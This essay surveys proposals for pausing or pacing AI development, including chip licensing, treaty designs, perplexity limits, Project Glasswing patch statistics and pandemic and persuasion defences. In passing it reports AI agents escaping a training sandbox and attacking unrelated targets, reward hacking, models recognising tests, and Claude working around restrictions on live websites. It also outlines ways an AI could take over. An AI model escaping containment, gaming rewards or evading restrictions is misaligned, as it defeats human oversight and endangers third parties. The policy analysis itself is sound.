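Buterin's rule that all three bodies must sign makes accidental stoppages more likely. If each body independently failed to sign in one week out of a thousand, at least one would fail about once every six years, stopping AI chips all over the world. If any two signatures were enough, two bodies would have to fail in the same week, which would happen about once in 6,400 years. But a thief would then need only two keys to keep chips running, and a single body that saw danger could no longer start a pause. A grace period of a few days would prevent many accidental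 stoppages with a smaller drawback, since it would only delay the start of a real pause.

The same mechanism could attract a hostile state, which might stop a country's hospitals, banks and defences at once by blocking the signatures. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* argues that even compulsory location checks would make American chips less secure and so endanger allies that depend on them. The objection is stronger for an off-switch, which can do much more harm than a location check.

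One of Petrie's stated goals is that nobody should be able to use the security blocks to stop legitimate work, steal data or alter results. He proposes having the design independently audited and a sample of finished chips taken apart to look for unauthorised changes. These precautions address hidden flaws in the chip, but they do less to stop an enemy from attacking or threatening the people who sign. That risk will grow as more essential services come to depend on AI.

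### Trust in exports and concentrated power

A foreign customer may not want to buy a chip that another country can switch off. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to ask about possible back doors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied there were any. If such suspicion leads customers to buy from makers outside the scheme, a pause covers fewer chips, and the table above shows how much losing even a tenth of that coverage matters.

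O'Gara and colleagues reply that hardware controls could also increase exports. A government that can confirm how a customer uses its chips, or disable chips that are diverted to other users, has less reason to forbid the sale. A country that could not otherwise buy the chips would benefit from this arrangement, but one that can already buy them without conditions would be worse off.

Buterin objects that most hardware regulation divides the world into a side to trust and a side to control. He mentions Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wants the US to gain a decisive lead and then use it to make China accept limits. Buterin thinks this could combine the dangers of an arms race with those of concentrated power, and would prefer to restrict everyone equally. Under his scheme, American and Chinese companies would lose the use of their chips in the same week. That makes the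 switch less useful as a weapon and could make it easier for other countries to accept.

It would still give three organisations extraordinary power. Any one of them could threaten to withhold its signature over a matter unrelated to AI safety, such as a trade dispute or its own budget. If two signatures were enough, no organisation could block a licence alone. Petrie leaves open who should decide, but says it should probably not be the chip makers, because they might approve a licence to avoid bad publicity.

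Licensing individual chips creates another danger, because a regulator could ask applicants where their chips are and how they use them. O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments could use such information for surveillance or to suppress legitimate work. Buterin's signature is better in this respect because everybody receives the same one, so nobody has to apply for it or explain what it is for.

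Few people would be directly affected at first. O'Gara and colleagues report that fewer than one in 400,000 chips made in 2023 was a high-end AI chip for data centres. A government might later want to extend the licence to personal computers, especially once those could run dangerous models. Buterin expects the inconvenience to protect the public from this, since few people would accept a laptop that had to go online every week for permission to keep working.

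## Pausing development across companies and countries

Licensed chips would give governments a way to carry out a pause, but governments and companies would first have to agree to one. A developer that stops alone bears all the losses from stopping, while its rivals keep building the systems that worried it.

In September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The company now argues for shared rules so that cautious developers don't fall behind.

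A pause by one country alone may also gain little time. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt work towards superintelligence, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In it, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if only the US paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

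### Why each side keeps going

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose two countries can each pause or continue AI development. A country that gets ahead gains 10, and one that falls behind loses 10. If both continue, they are equally likely to get ahead. Each would lose 100 in a catastrophe, which has a probability of 5% if both continue, 4% if only one does and zero if both pause.

| | B pauses | B continues |
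|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −14, B: 6 |
| **A continues** | A: 6, B: −14 | A: −5, B: −5 |

Country A does better by continuing, whatever B does. If B pauses, A gets 6 by continuing and 0 by pausing. If B continues, A gets −5 by continuing and −14 by pausing. B faces the same choice, so both continue and get −5 each, although they would each get 0 if both paused.

A penalty changes this only if violators think they are likely enough to be caught. With a penalty of 20 and a one-in-four chance of detection, the expected penalty for cheating is 5, which is less than the 6 a country gains by continuing alone. If the chance of detection rises to one in two, the expected penalty is 10, and pausing becomes the better choice whatever the other country does.

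Verification can help even without a penalty. If inspectors find a secret project early, the other country can resume before it has lost much. Suppose early detection cuts the advantage of getting ahead from 10 to 3. Continuing alone is then worth −1, so a country that expects its rival to pause has no reason to cheat.

Each country's choice also depends on how dangerous it thinks development is. If both countries think the risk is four times as high, continuing alone is worth −6 and racing each other is worth −20, so each would rather pause if the other does. But pausing alone is worth −26, so a country will pause only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. If only one country believes the risk is higher, the other will continue, and the worried country does better to continue as well.

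The table assumes that a rival moves at the same speed whether or not the leader slows down, which may be wrong when the leader is the US. *America First* starts from the claim that only one country can produce a frontier model, and asks whether the US could slow down without a deal. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends starting with domestic rules, partly because the American models that Chinese companies learn from would then be less capable. Nobody has measured how much Chinese progress depends on American models, but if it depends on them heavily, a modest slowdown would reduce the US lead only slightly.

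### Four published plans

An agreement to pause has to specify what it limits, what triggers it, who checks compliance and what happens to violators. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would combine controls in chips, tracking of chips and their buyers, and legal rules such as export controls. They compare it to income tax, where the law sets the rate, employers withhold the money in advance and auditors check afterwards.

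In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the US and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls this policy Plan A because it is recommending the policy, not predicting it. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar summarise a bill they announced in September 2026.

| | Compute Pause Button | MIRI's draft agreement | Plan A | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
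|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Training runs above a compute threshold | Training runs above 10^24 operations, and research that leads towards superintelligence | Very fast progress driven by AI doing AI research | Superintelligence permanently; other advanced AI development temporarily |
| What starts it | A training run that would cross the threshold | The agreement coming into force | A deal between the US and China | The bill becoming law |
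| Who checks | Auditors of supply chains and computing logs | Inspectors at data centres, and each country's intelligence agencies | Outsiders, using the research details that training centres must publish | A new federal agency |
| What happens to violators | Fines and seizure of chips | Sanctions at first, then other steps to disrupt the project | If the deal collapses, each country can disable chips the other has added since it began | Up to 20 years in prison; a "corporate death penalty" for companies |

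### What to limit

Training compute is the easiest of these to measure. MIRI's draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. The upper limit is strict, since training Kimi K2.5 took almost six times as much compute. People could keep using existing models under MIRI's draft, whereas Buterin's soft pause would cut the compute available for every use.

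A fixed limit on compute becomes looser as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, 10^24 operations will achieve in three years what takes 2.7 × 10^25 now. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts lower the limit whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than before.

Scher and colleagues doubt that revising a threshold would be enough, because some advances come all at once. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. They would therefore restrict research on more capable general AI, though they admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea".

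To enforce this, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, and a count of skilled people leaves out that work. Inspectors would also have to monitor what existing models do on the chips that run them, which is more intrusive than checking for large training runs.

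Sanders and Casar would limit capability directly. Their definition of superintelligence includes any system that matches or exceeds people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. Read broadly, this may already cover the leading models, which match or beat skilled people at much of mathematics and programming. A second definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This is closer to the danger, but letting a system attempt it would not be a safe test.

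The remaining option is to limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build its successors. California's November 2026 recommendations include such a limit, but a federal law could override any limit the state adopted. Even without such a law, a company might move the restricted work to another state.

Such a cap would also need an agreed measurement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its compute. These figures are useful, but it is hard to say how much of a discovery to credit to AI when a person chose the question and a thousand agents ran the experiments. The company also collects the data itself, so outsiders would need access to check it.

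### When to stop and who enforces it

Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer a compute threshold as the trigger because it is objective and takes effect before a dangerous capability appears. They would not rely on tests for dangerous capabilities, since a test finds only the dangers its designers thought of. Scher and colleagues add that waiting is risky even if the tests are good, because once somebody has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe, governments have to control every computer that can run it.

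The drawback of an early trigger is that governments would have to stop profitable work without evidence of harm. Buterin's soft pause would wait until an AI system began to behave dangerously, which is easier to accept politically but depends on people noticing in time. OpenAI's staff saw several warnings before the Hugging Face break-in and continued testing.

In MIRI's draft, the US and China would lead a council that governs the agreement, and each could verify compliance independently. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors would need continuous physical access until engineers developed reliable controls inside the chips.

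A government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. That reply is persuasive only to people who expect superintelligence soon. Others would be accepting new surveillance to prevent something they think is remote.

Prison sentences can deter American executives but not a foreign government. Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy and sanctions against states and, if those failed, use "other means" to disrupt the work, which could include force. The threat of force might deter a small country, but attacking a Chinese or American data centre could start a war between nuclear powers. An agreement between the US and China therefore depends less on punishment than on detecting violations early and on each side's ability to resume development.

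### Company proposals in autumn 2026

The heads of several AI companies began calling for a slowdown in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, wrote that he had changed his mind because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and because OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

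His plan begins with outside evaluators who work inside each company and can check whether it keeps its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. The US and other democracies would also try to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

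In November, Amodei (2026) called a pause in development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and asked for laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. According to Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, likewise supported shared standards and independent auditors but said that pacing does not mean stopping.

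In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A general slowdown could help a leading company stay ahead. This conflict of interest doesn't make Amodei's warning false, but it is a good reason for somebody else to set the limits and check them.

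So far the limits are voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord in September that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. A company that expects its rivals to keep such promises can still gain by breaking its own. Publicity may deter companies from doing so somewhat if evaluators are free to report what they find.

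On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to violators.

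### Perplexity as a measure of capability

OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Suppose it gives the words that a writer actually used probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, so the model was on average as uncertain as somebody choosing among four equally likely words. For N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the formula is:

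perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

One proposal would limit AI capability by setting minimum levels of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts, with lower values meaning better predictions. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. Companies would promise not to go below each level until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the proposal a week before Sam Altman and Greg Brockman did.

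Unlike a threshold on training compute, perplexity accounts for better algorithms, which let a model predict text more accurately with the same amount of compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes someone at METR who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but considers it much better than compute alone for this reason.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but gave three objections to basing a limit on it. Loss misses much of what makes models capable, because companies measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. It is also easy to game, and a limit on it would push companies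 to do more reinforcement learning instead.

The last objection is the most serious. Compute thresholds became less useful when developers shifted spending from training to inference, and a limit on perplexity would similarly encourage them to shift toward reinforcement learning. That could also make models less safe. Scher and colleagues note that reasoning models, which depend heavily on reinforcement learning, are especially prone to reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way their developers did not intend.

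Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than this suggests. Pachocki wanted to base limits on loss together with other measurements, and Kaplan is eager to work on shared measures. A limit could combine perplexity with tests of the finished model and a measure of how much research AI is doing. To evade it, a company would have to make its progress look smaller on all three, although each extra measure would give the companies more to argue about.

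### Military exemptions

The military exemptions that Buterin expects could undo an agreement to pause. If the US stops its companies but lets the Pentagon keep developing AI, China has to assume that the US is still racing, and will probably race too. Sanders and Casar would ban any "person or entity" from developing superintelligence, but their summary does not mention the armed forces.

MIRI's draft avoids part of the problem by limiting large groups of chips whoever owns them. Armies could keep using existing AI models, so they would give up only future advantages. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Al Ramiah and colleagues cite as one model, offers some precedent because it binds armed forces and allows inspections of military sites.

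The comparison with chemical weapons is imperfect, because few generals thought those weapons would decide a major war, and some may think superintelligence would. Inspections could also reveal military secrets, a drawback that Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Armed forces are most likely to accept a pause if they believe they could not control what they were building, since a weapon that might act against them would give them little advantage.

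### Rivalry between the US and China

The US has far more AI compute than China, which has received about a seventh as much as the US since 2022. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

A large lead can make the leader unwilling to pause even if verification is perfect. Suppose the US in the earlier example has a 90% chance of winning the race. Its expected gain from rivalry is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, or 3 after subtracting the 5 it expects to lose from a catastrophe. Racing is now better for the US than a mutual pause, which is worth 0. It would prefer the pause only if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above 8%.

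Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI and should not squander their advantage in compute. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, would therefore keep restricting chip exports to China while seeking cooperation on safety. The restrictions protect the American lead during a slowdown, but they give China less reason to agree to one. If the US wanted a binding limit on Chinese training, it would probably have to offer something in return, such as access to compute for permitted uses.

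The lead can also be a reason to slow down, because a country that is well ahead can spend a few months on safety without losing first place. Meanwhile, the US and China can prepare for a larger agreement. The White House has taken steps to set up an incident hotline with China, and IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the two countries use their existing talks on AI to draft guidelines and develop ways to verify them. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

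### Secret sites

A country might sign a pause agreement but keep training AI models at a hidden data centre. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that large secret government sites probably did not exist yet, but that governments might build some as they recognised what superintelligence would mean for their power. The researchers proposed searching for such sites by combining sales records, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections.

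A hidden site with more chips could reach a training limit sooner. An H100 chip performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second during training, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations, which is why the draft leaves small groups of chips alone. A thousand chips could reach that limit in a month, but would need about eight years to reach 10^26, the scale at which California's SB 53 begins to apply.

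A small hidden site could break the rules without coming close to the frontier, and a site large enough to overtake everyone would be harder to hide. This argument weakens as algorithms improve, which is another reason Scher and colleagues give for restricting research. They also want inspectors to find chips that companies already own, because they think the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips exist, not on their share of all chips.

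### The jump when a pause ends

If developers stop training large models but keep buying chips and improving algorithms, they will have many more chips and much better algorithms when they restart. Suppose a pause lasts three years while the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. The stock would be about 16 times as large and the algorithms 27 times as efficient, so the largest training run could be equivalent to one using about 420 times as much computing power before the pause. Progress that might have taken three years could happen in a few months, leaving little time to notice problems.

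That is close to the worst case, because researchers cannot test many ideas without large experiments, and companies would probably buy fewer chips if they could not train new models. The worst case also partly conflicts with wolajacy's fear that a pause would frighten investors and lead to a long AI winter, since fewer chips would pile up if investors left, and continued spending would prevent a winter.

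An agreement can also reduce the jump by limiting what accumulates. If the stock of chips doesn't grow and algorithms improve only 1.5-fold a year, the 420-fold increase falls to about 3.4-fold. Plan A instead lets progress continue at roughly its historical pace, so that less builds up. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Plan A's authors believe that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

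An agreement could also collapse suddenly. Under Plan A, each country could then disable the chips the other had added since the deal, which would remove much of the reward for breaking the agreement. But this power would also let each country damage the other's economy, and the threat would grow as more businesses came to depend on those chips.

Destroying existing chips and the factories that make them would be safer in one respect, because a country that left the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues propose keeping the chips so that people can still use existing AI. They expect strong verification and enforcement to stop a country that breaks out of the agreement, though they concede such a country might move fast.

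### The cost of delayed benefits

A pause could lead to deaths by delaying cures. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Suppose those cures would prevent 20 million deaths a year, about a third of the total. If a one-year pause delayed them by a year, 20 million more people would die. That is 0.25% of the 8 billion people alive today, so if the pause reduced the risk of human extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points, it would be expected to prevent more deaths among them than it caused.

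A short pause is easy to justify, provided the extra time makes AI safer. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk, because current models show many of the faults researchers need to understand.

The halt that MIRI wants is harder to justify because it could last decades. On the same assumptions, a 20-year delay would lead to 400 million deaths, so it would have to reduce the risk of extinction by more than five percentage points to be justified. Somebody who puts the risk at 10%, as Scher and colleagues say many experts do, would need to believe that the halt removed over half of it. Somebody who puts it at 1% could not justify the halt even if it removed all of the risk, unless they also counted future generations.

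These calculations probably overstate the benefits lost in a well-designed pause. MIRI's draft allows existing models and specialised systems such as self-driving cars, and medical researchers could keep using AI to look for treatments. If they achieved half of the expected benefits this way, the 20-year halt would need to reduce the risk by only 2.5 percentage points to be worthwhile. A cut to all computing power would preserve much less of the medical research, because medical laboratories would lose their chips too.

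## What must be in place before a stopgap ends

When a stopgap ends, dangerous capabilities will be cheap and widespread, so the world must be able to withstand them by then without relying on a few companies to hold back.

Buterin works out which defences to build by asking how an AI could take over the world. It could hack computers, create a "super-plague", or convince people to trust it or to distrust one another. Defences against these attacks would also help against people who misuse AI. But they would not show whether a new model is safe to release, and somebody has to keep checking developers for as long as they build such models. The table therefore includes evidence of safety and lasting institutions.

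| Work | Goal | Sign that the goal is met |
|---|---|---|
| Computer security | Nobody can use a downloadable model to break into essential systems | Owners install fixes before attackers can use the flaws |
| Biological defence | A new pathogen cannot spread widely, whoever made it | Each infected person infects fewer than one other, even before there is a vaccine |
| Protection against manipulation | People can find out what is true during a campaign to mislead them | Corrections reach most readers in time to matter |
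| Evidence of safety | Developers can show that a model is safe before they use or release it | Outsiders predict how models will behave, and later incidents rarely surprise them |
| Lasting institutions | Independent bodies check developers and keep their rules up to date | The rules cover a new kind of dangerous model before it hurts anyone |

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried to gain time for computer security in April 2026. It had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It shared the model with Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and others instead of releasing it, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything as good (Anthropic, 2026). About 50 organisations joined this effort, Project Glasswing, at the start. In June Anthropic invited about 150 more, according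 to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

Outside tests support part of Anthropic's claim. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. Epoch AI concluded in June that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models.

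The partners found many flaws, whichever model deserves the credit. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a report on the first weeks, counts over 10,000 of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier. By July the partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws of all severities, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic surveyed only some of the partners to get that figure and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

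It is much less clear how many of these flaws the partners repaired. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders cannot see what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

There is more information about open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in this software and what happens to them. These were the figures on November 2, 2026.

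| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported. In May they had patched 75 of the 530 most serious ones, or 14%, so the backlog grew about as fast as the repairs. Since the project began, maintainers have patched about 90 flaws a month. At that rate, the other 4,458 would take them over four years. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because patches always lag behind reports and some of the reports are recent.

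The security company VulnCheck gives an even lower number of fixes, 217, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) also reports this number. VulnCheck took it from Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws, while the 629 comes from Anthropic's summary for the same date. Cornelißen compared VulnCheck's analysis with Anthropic's figures and found only part of the criticism justified. Even by the higher count, fixes lag far behind the number of flaws found.

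Some of the reports also waste maintainers' time. The outside firms confirmed 94% of the flaws they reviewed, but Anthropic sends many reports without that check. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 such reports when VulnCheck wrote about them. They rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities and rated the other six low-severity. The firms' confirmation rate and curl's results measure different things, because Anthropic counts a bug as real even if the maintainer sees no reason to fix it.

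The main shortage is of people to fix the flaws. Anthropic found that a serious flaw takes two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers asked it to report flaws more slowly. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, even when banks and hospitals depend on their work. Companies fixing their own code were much faster and used another Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

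Buterin has a proposal for paying people like them. Donors tend to fund visible applications and overlook the obscure components they depend on. Under his "deep funding", jurors answer small questions, such as which of two components contributed more to a larger project. Competing AI models then estimate answers to the questions the jurors did not have time for, and the organisers give the most weight to the models that agree best with the jurors. This could direct money to neglected software, though a maintainer with no spare hours may not be able to use the money quickly.

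AI can write patches too, but somebody has to check them. The Hacker News cites work by the companies 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written patches can introduce new security flaws.

### How long the head start lasted

Glasswing's partners had the strongest hacking model largely to themselves for about two months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a comparable jump in the same month, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, so Anthropic's restraint alone could not have kept the capability from spreading. On June 9 Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. Its safeguards sent some risky requests to a weaker model.

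Open-weight models took longer to catch up. In July, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes tested the cyber capabilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

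Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4. In AISI's tests on three new simulated networks, it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, though neither model could complete the hardest network. Closed models have improved since June, and AISI thinks their lead has broadly held. If Mythos 5 was at least as capable as the April preview, open-weight models took just under seven months to catch up with the preview.

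VulnCheck tracked 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had so far exploited only two. Maintainers may have fixed the flaws in time, or most of them may never have been much use to an attacker. Either way, the number is weak evidence about flaws that nobody has disclosed yet.

Hurried repairs can also break things. According to the Associated Press in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026), the director of national intelligence attributed an outage at the US National Security Agency that month to rapid patching of flaws that AI had found. Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase and Apple had outages within the same week, but the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack caused them.

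Testing a fix for a month protects a hospital from a faulty update but leaves it exposed to attackers, who can use AI to work out the flaw from the fix. It is better to install the fix on a few machines first, watch them for a day, and keep a way to undo it. Hospitals that also separate their medical equipment from their office network lose less if an update is faulty or patching fails to prevent an attack.

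From January 2027, Anthropic plans to publish details of serious flaws after 30 days, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Its present policy allows 90. In *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, Anthropic also promises to provide a possible patch when it has one and to try to agree with maintainers on a pace they can sustain. The average repair takes two weeks, so 30 days is usually enough if the maintainer can start straight away and users install the result.

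### Proofs and new cryptography

Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property on every input the proof covers, and a computer checks each step of the proof. It can rule out a whole class of flaws, whereas a patch removes one flaw and testing shows only that the program works on the inputs somebody tried.

Until recently, formal verification took too much expert work to be practical for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. Claude found bugs in some of the libraries and patched them before completing the proofs.

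This is good evidence that a stronger kind of defence is becoming practical, though each proof covers only what it states. One shows that single-threaded test programs built from a particular library cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. It does not cover larger inputs or other kinds of error. A program proven never to crash could still give a patient's records to anyone who asks.

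The cryptography that protects internet traffic needs replacing as well. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the methods now in use. They withheld the details and said the weaknesses did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Withholding the details is another stopgap, since somebody else may find the same weaknesses.

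Both companies rescheduled their own move to the new standards for the first half of 2027, earlier than they had planned. Three days before the announcement, the NSA had urged the most sensitive US networks to speed up theirs. Replacing an algorithm protects against everyone who can break the old one, but old equipment may not be able to run the new one. Attackers can also record encrypted messages today and read them later, so messages that must stay secret for years need the new standards first.

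The new standards will need upkeep too. In late November Anthropic published a new quantum attack on problems related to those that some of the standards rely on. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack does not break the standards. The group expects the attack to improve but still recommends switching to the new standards.

### Pandemics and persuasion

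Buterin illustrates biological defence with a story set in 2042. Sensors in sewage find a new virus early, pocket devices detect it in the air, and filters clean the air in most buildings. About 60% of people wear a mask when their device sounds an alarm and stay at home if they test positive. The outbreak dies out within two months.

A calculation shows why that could work. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and filtered air halves that to 1.5. If 60% of people then cut the number they infect by two-thirds, the average falls to 1.5 × (0.4 + 0.6 × ⅓) = 0.9. Because that is below one, the outbreak shrinks without a vaccine. Without the filters, the same behaviour would leave the average at 1.8, and the outbreak would keep growing.

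Clean air also works against any airborne disease, including one nobody has identified. It would reduce ordinary flu too, so the money is well spent even if nobody ever releases an engineered virus. The difficulty is the number of buildings, because somebody has to install and maintain each filter, whereas a software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight.

The evidence on readiness from 2025 and 2026 is discouraging. In May 2025 World Health Organization members adopted a pandemic agreement but left the terms for sharing pathogens and vaccines to later negotiations. That August the US health department began winding down 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million, although mRNA is among the fastest ways to make a vaccine against a new virus. Meanwhile, OpenAI's June 2026 warning about novices and biological threats showed that the danger had grown.

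Efforts to stop dangerous material at its source have gone somewhat better. Companies that make DNA to order use software to look for sequences from dangerous organisms. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) found that this software missed many harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. Its developers then improved it, and on average it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. These improvements don't help when a supplier does not screen its orders.

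Buterin points to prediction markets and Community Notes as protection against manipulation. Community Notes lets users of the social network X write corrections to misleading posts, and a note appears when people who usually disagree find it helpful. That makes it hard for one political side or company to control what counts as true. Buterin also mentions Taiwan's experiments with liability for false advertising as a way to encourage this kind of defence.

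Community notes reduce the spread of false posts, but they often arrive late. Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, found that a note cut later reposts by about 46%, but cut reposts over a post's whole life by only about 12%, because most of the sharing had already happened. Faster notes would do more, and AI could help draft them.

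Public corrections also do nothing about chatbot conversations that only the user sees. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with almost 77,000 people and found that further training could make a chatbot up to 51% more persuasive. The methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A second AI system that checks claims for the user might help, but the user would have to know which system to trust.

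### What developers can show about their models

Developers can show that a model's safeguards stop particular attacks. For example, Anthropic tried 50 hacking tasks on Claude Opus 5.5, according to The Hacker News. For ordinary users, the safeguards blocked all 50 at the first prompt. Security teams vetted by Anthropic can get a version with fewer restrictions. For those approved to carry out test attacks, the safeguards blocked none of the tasks, and the model completed 34, as many as it did with no safeguards.

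Even if the safeguards succeed in all 50 tests, they could still fail on nearly 6% of such tasks. If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n, which stays above 5% as long as p is below about 3/n. At a failure rate of nearly 6%, an attacker who tried 1,000 different tasks might get through on almost 60. To show with 95% confidence that the safeguards fail less than once in a million uses, a developer would need about 3 million tests without a failure.

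Even that many tests would help only if they resembled real use. Bengio and colleagues warn that models have become better at recognizing tests, and a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently elsewhere. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The company said the effects were minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

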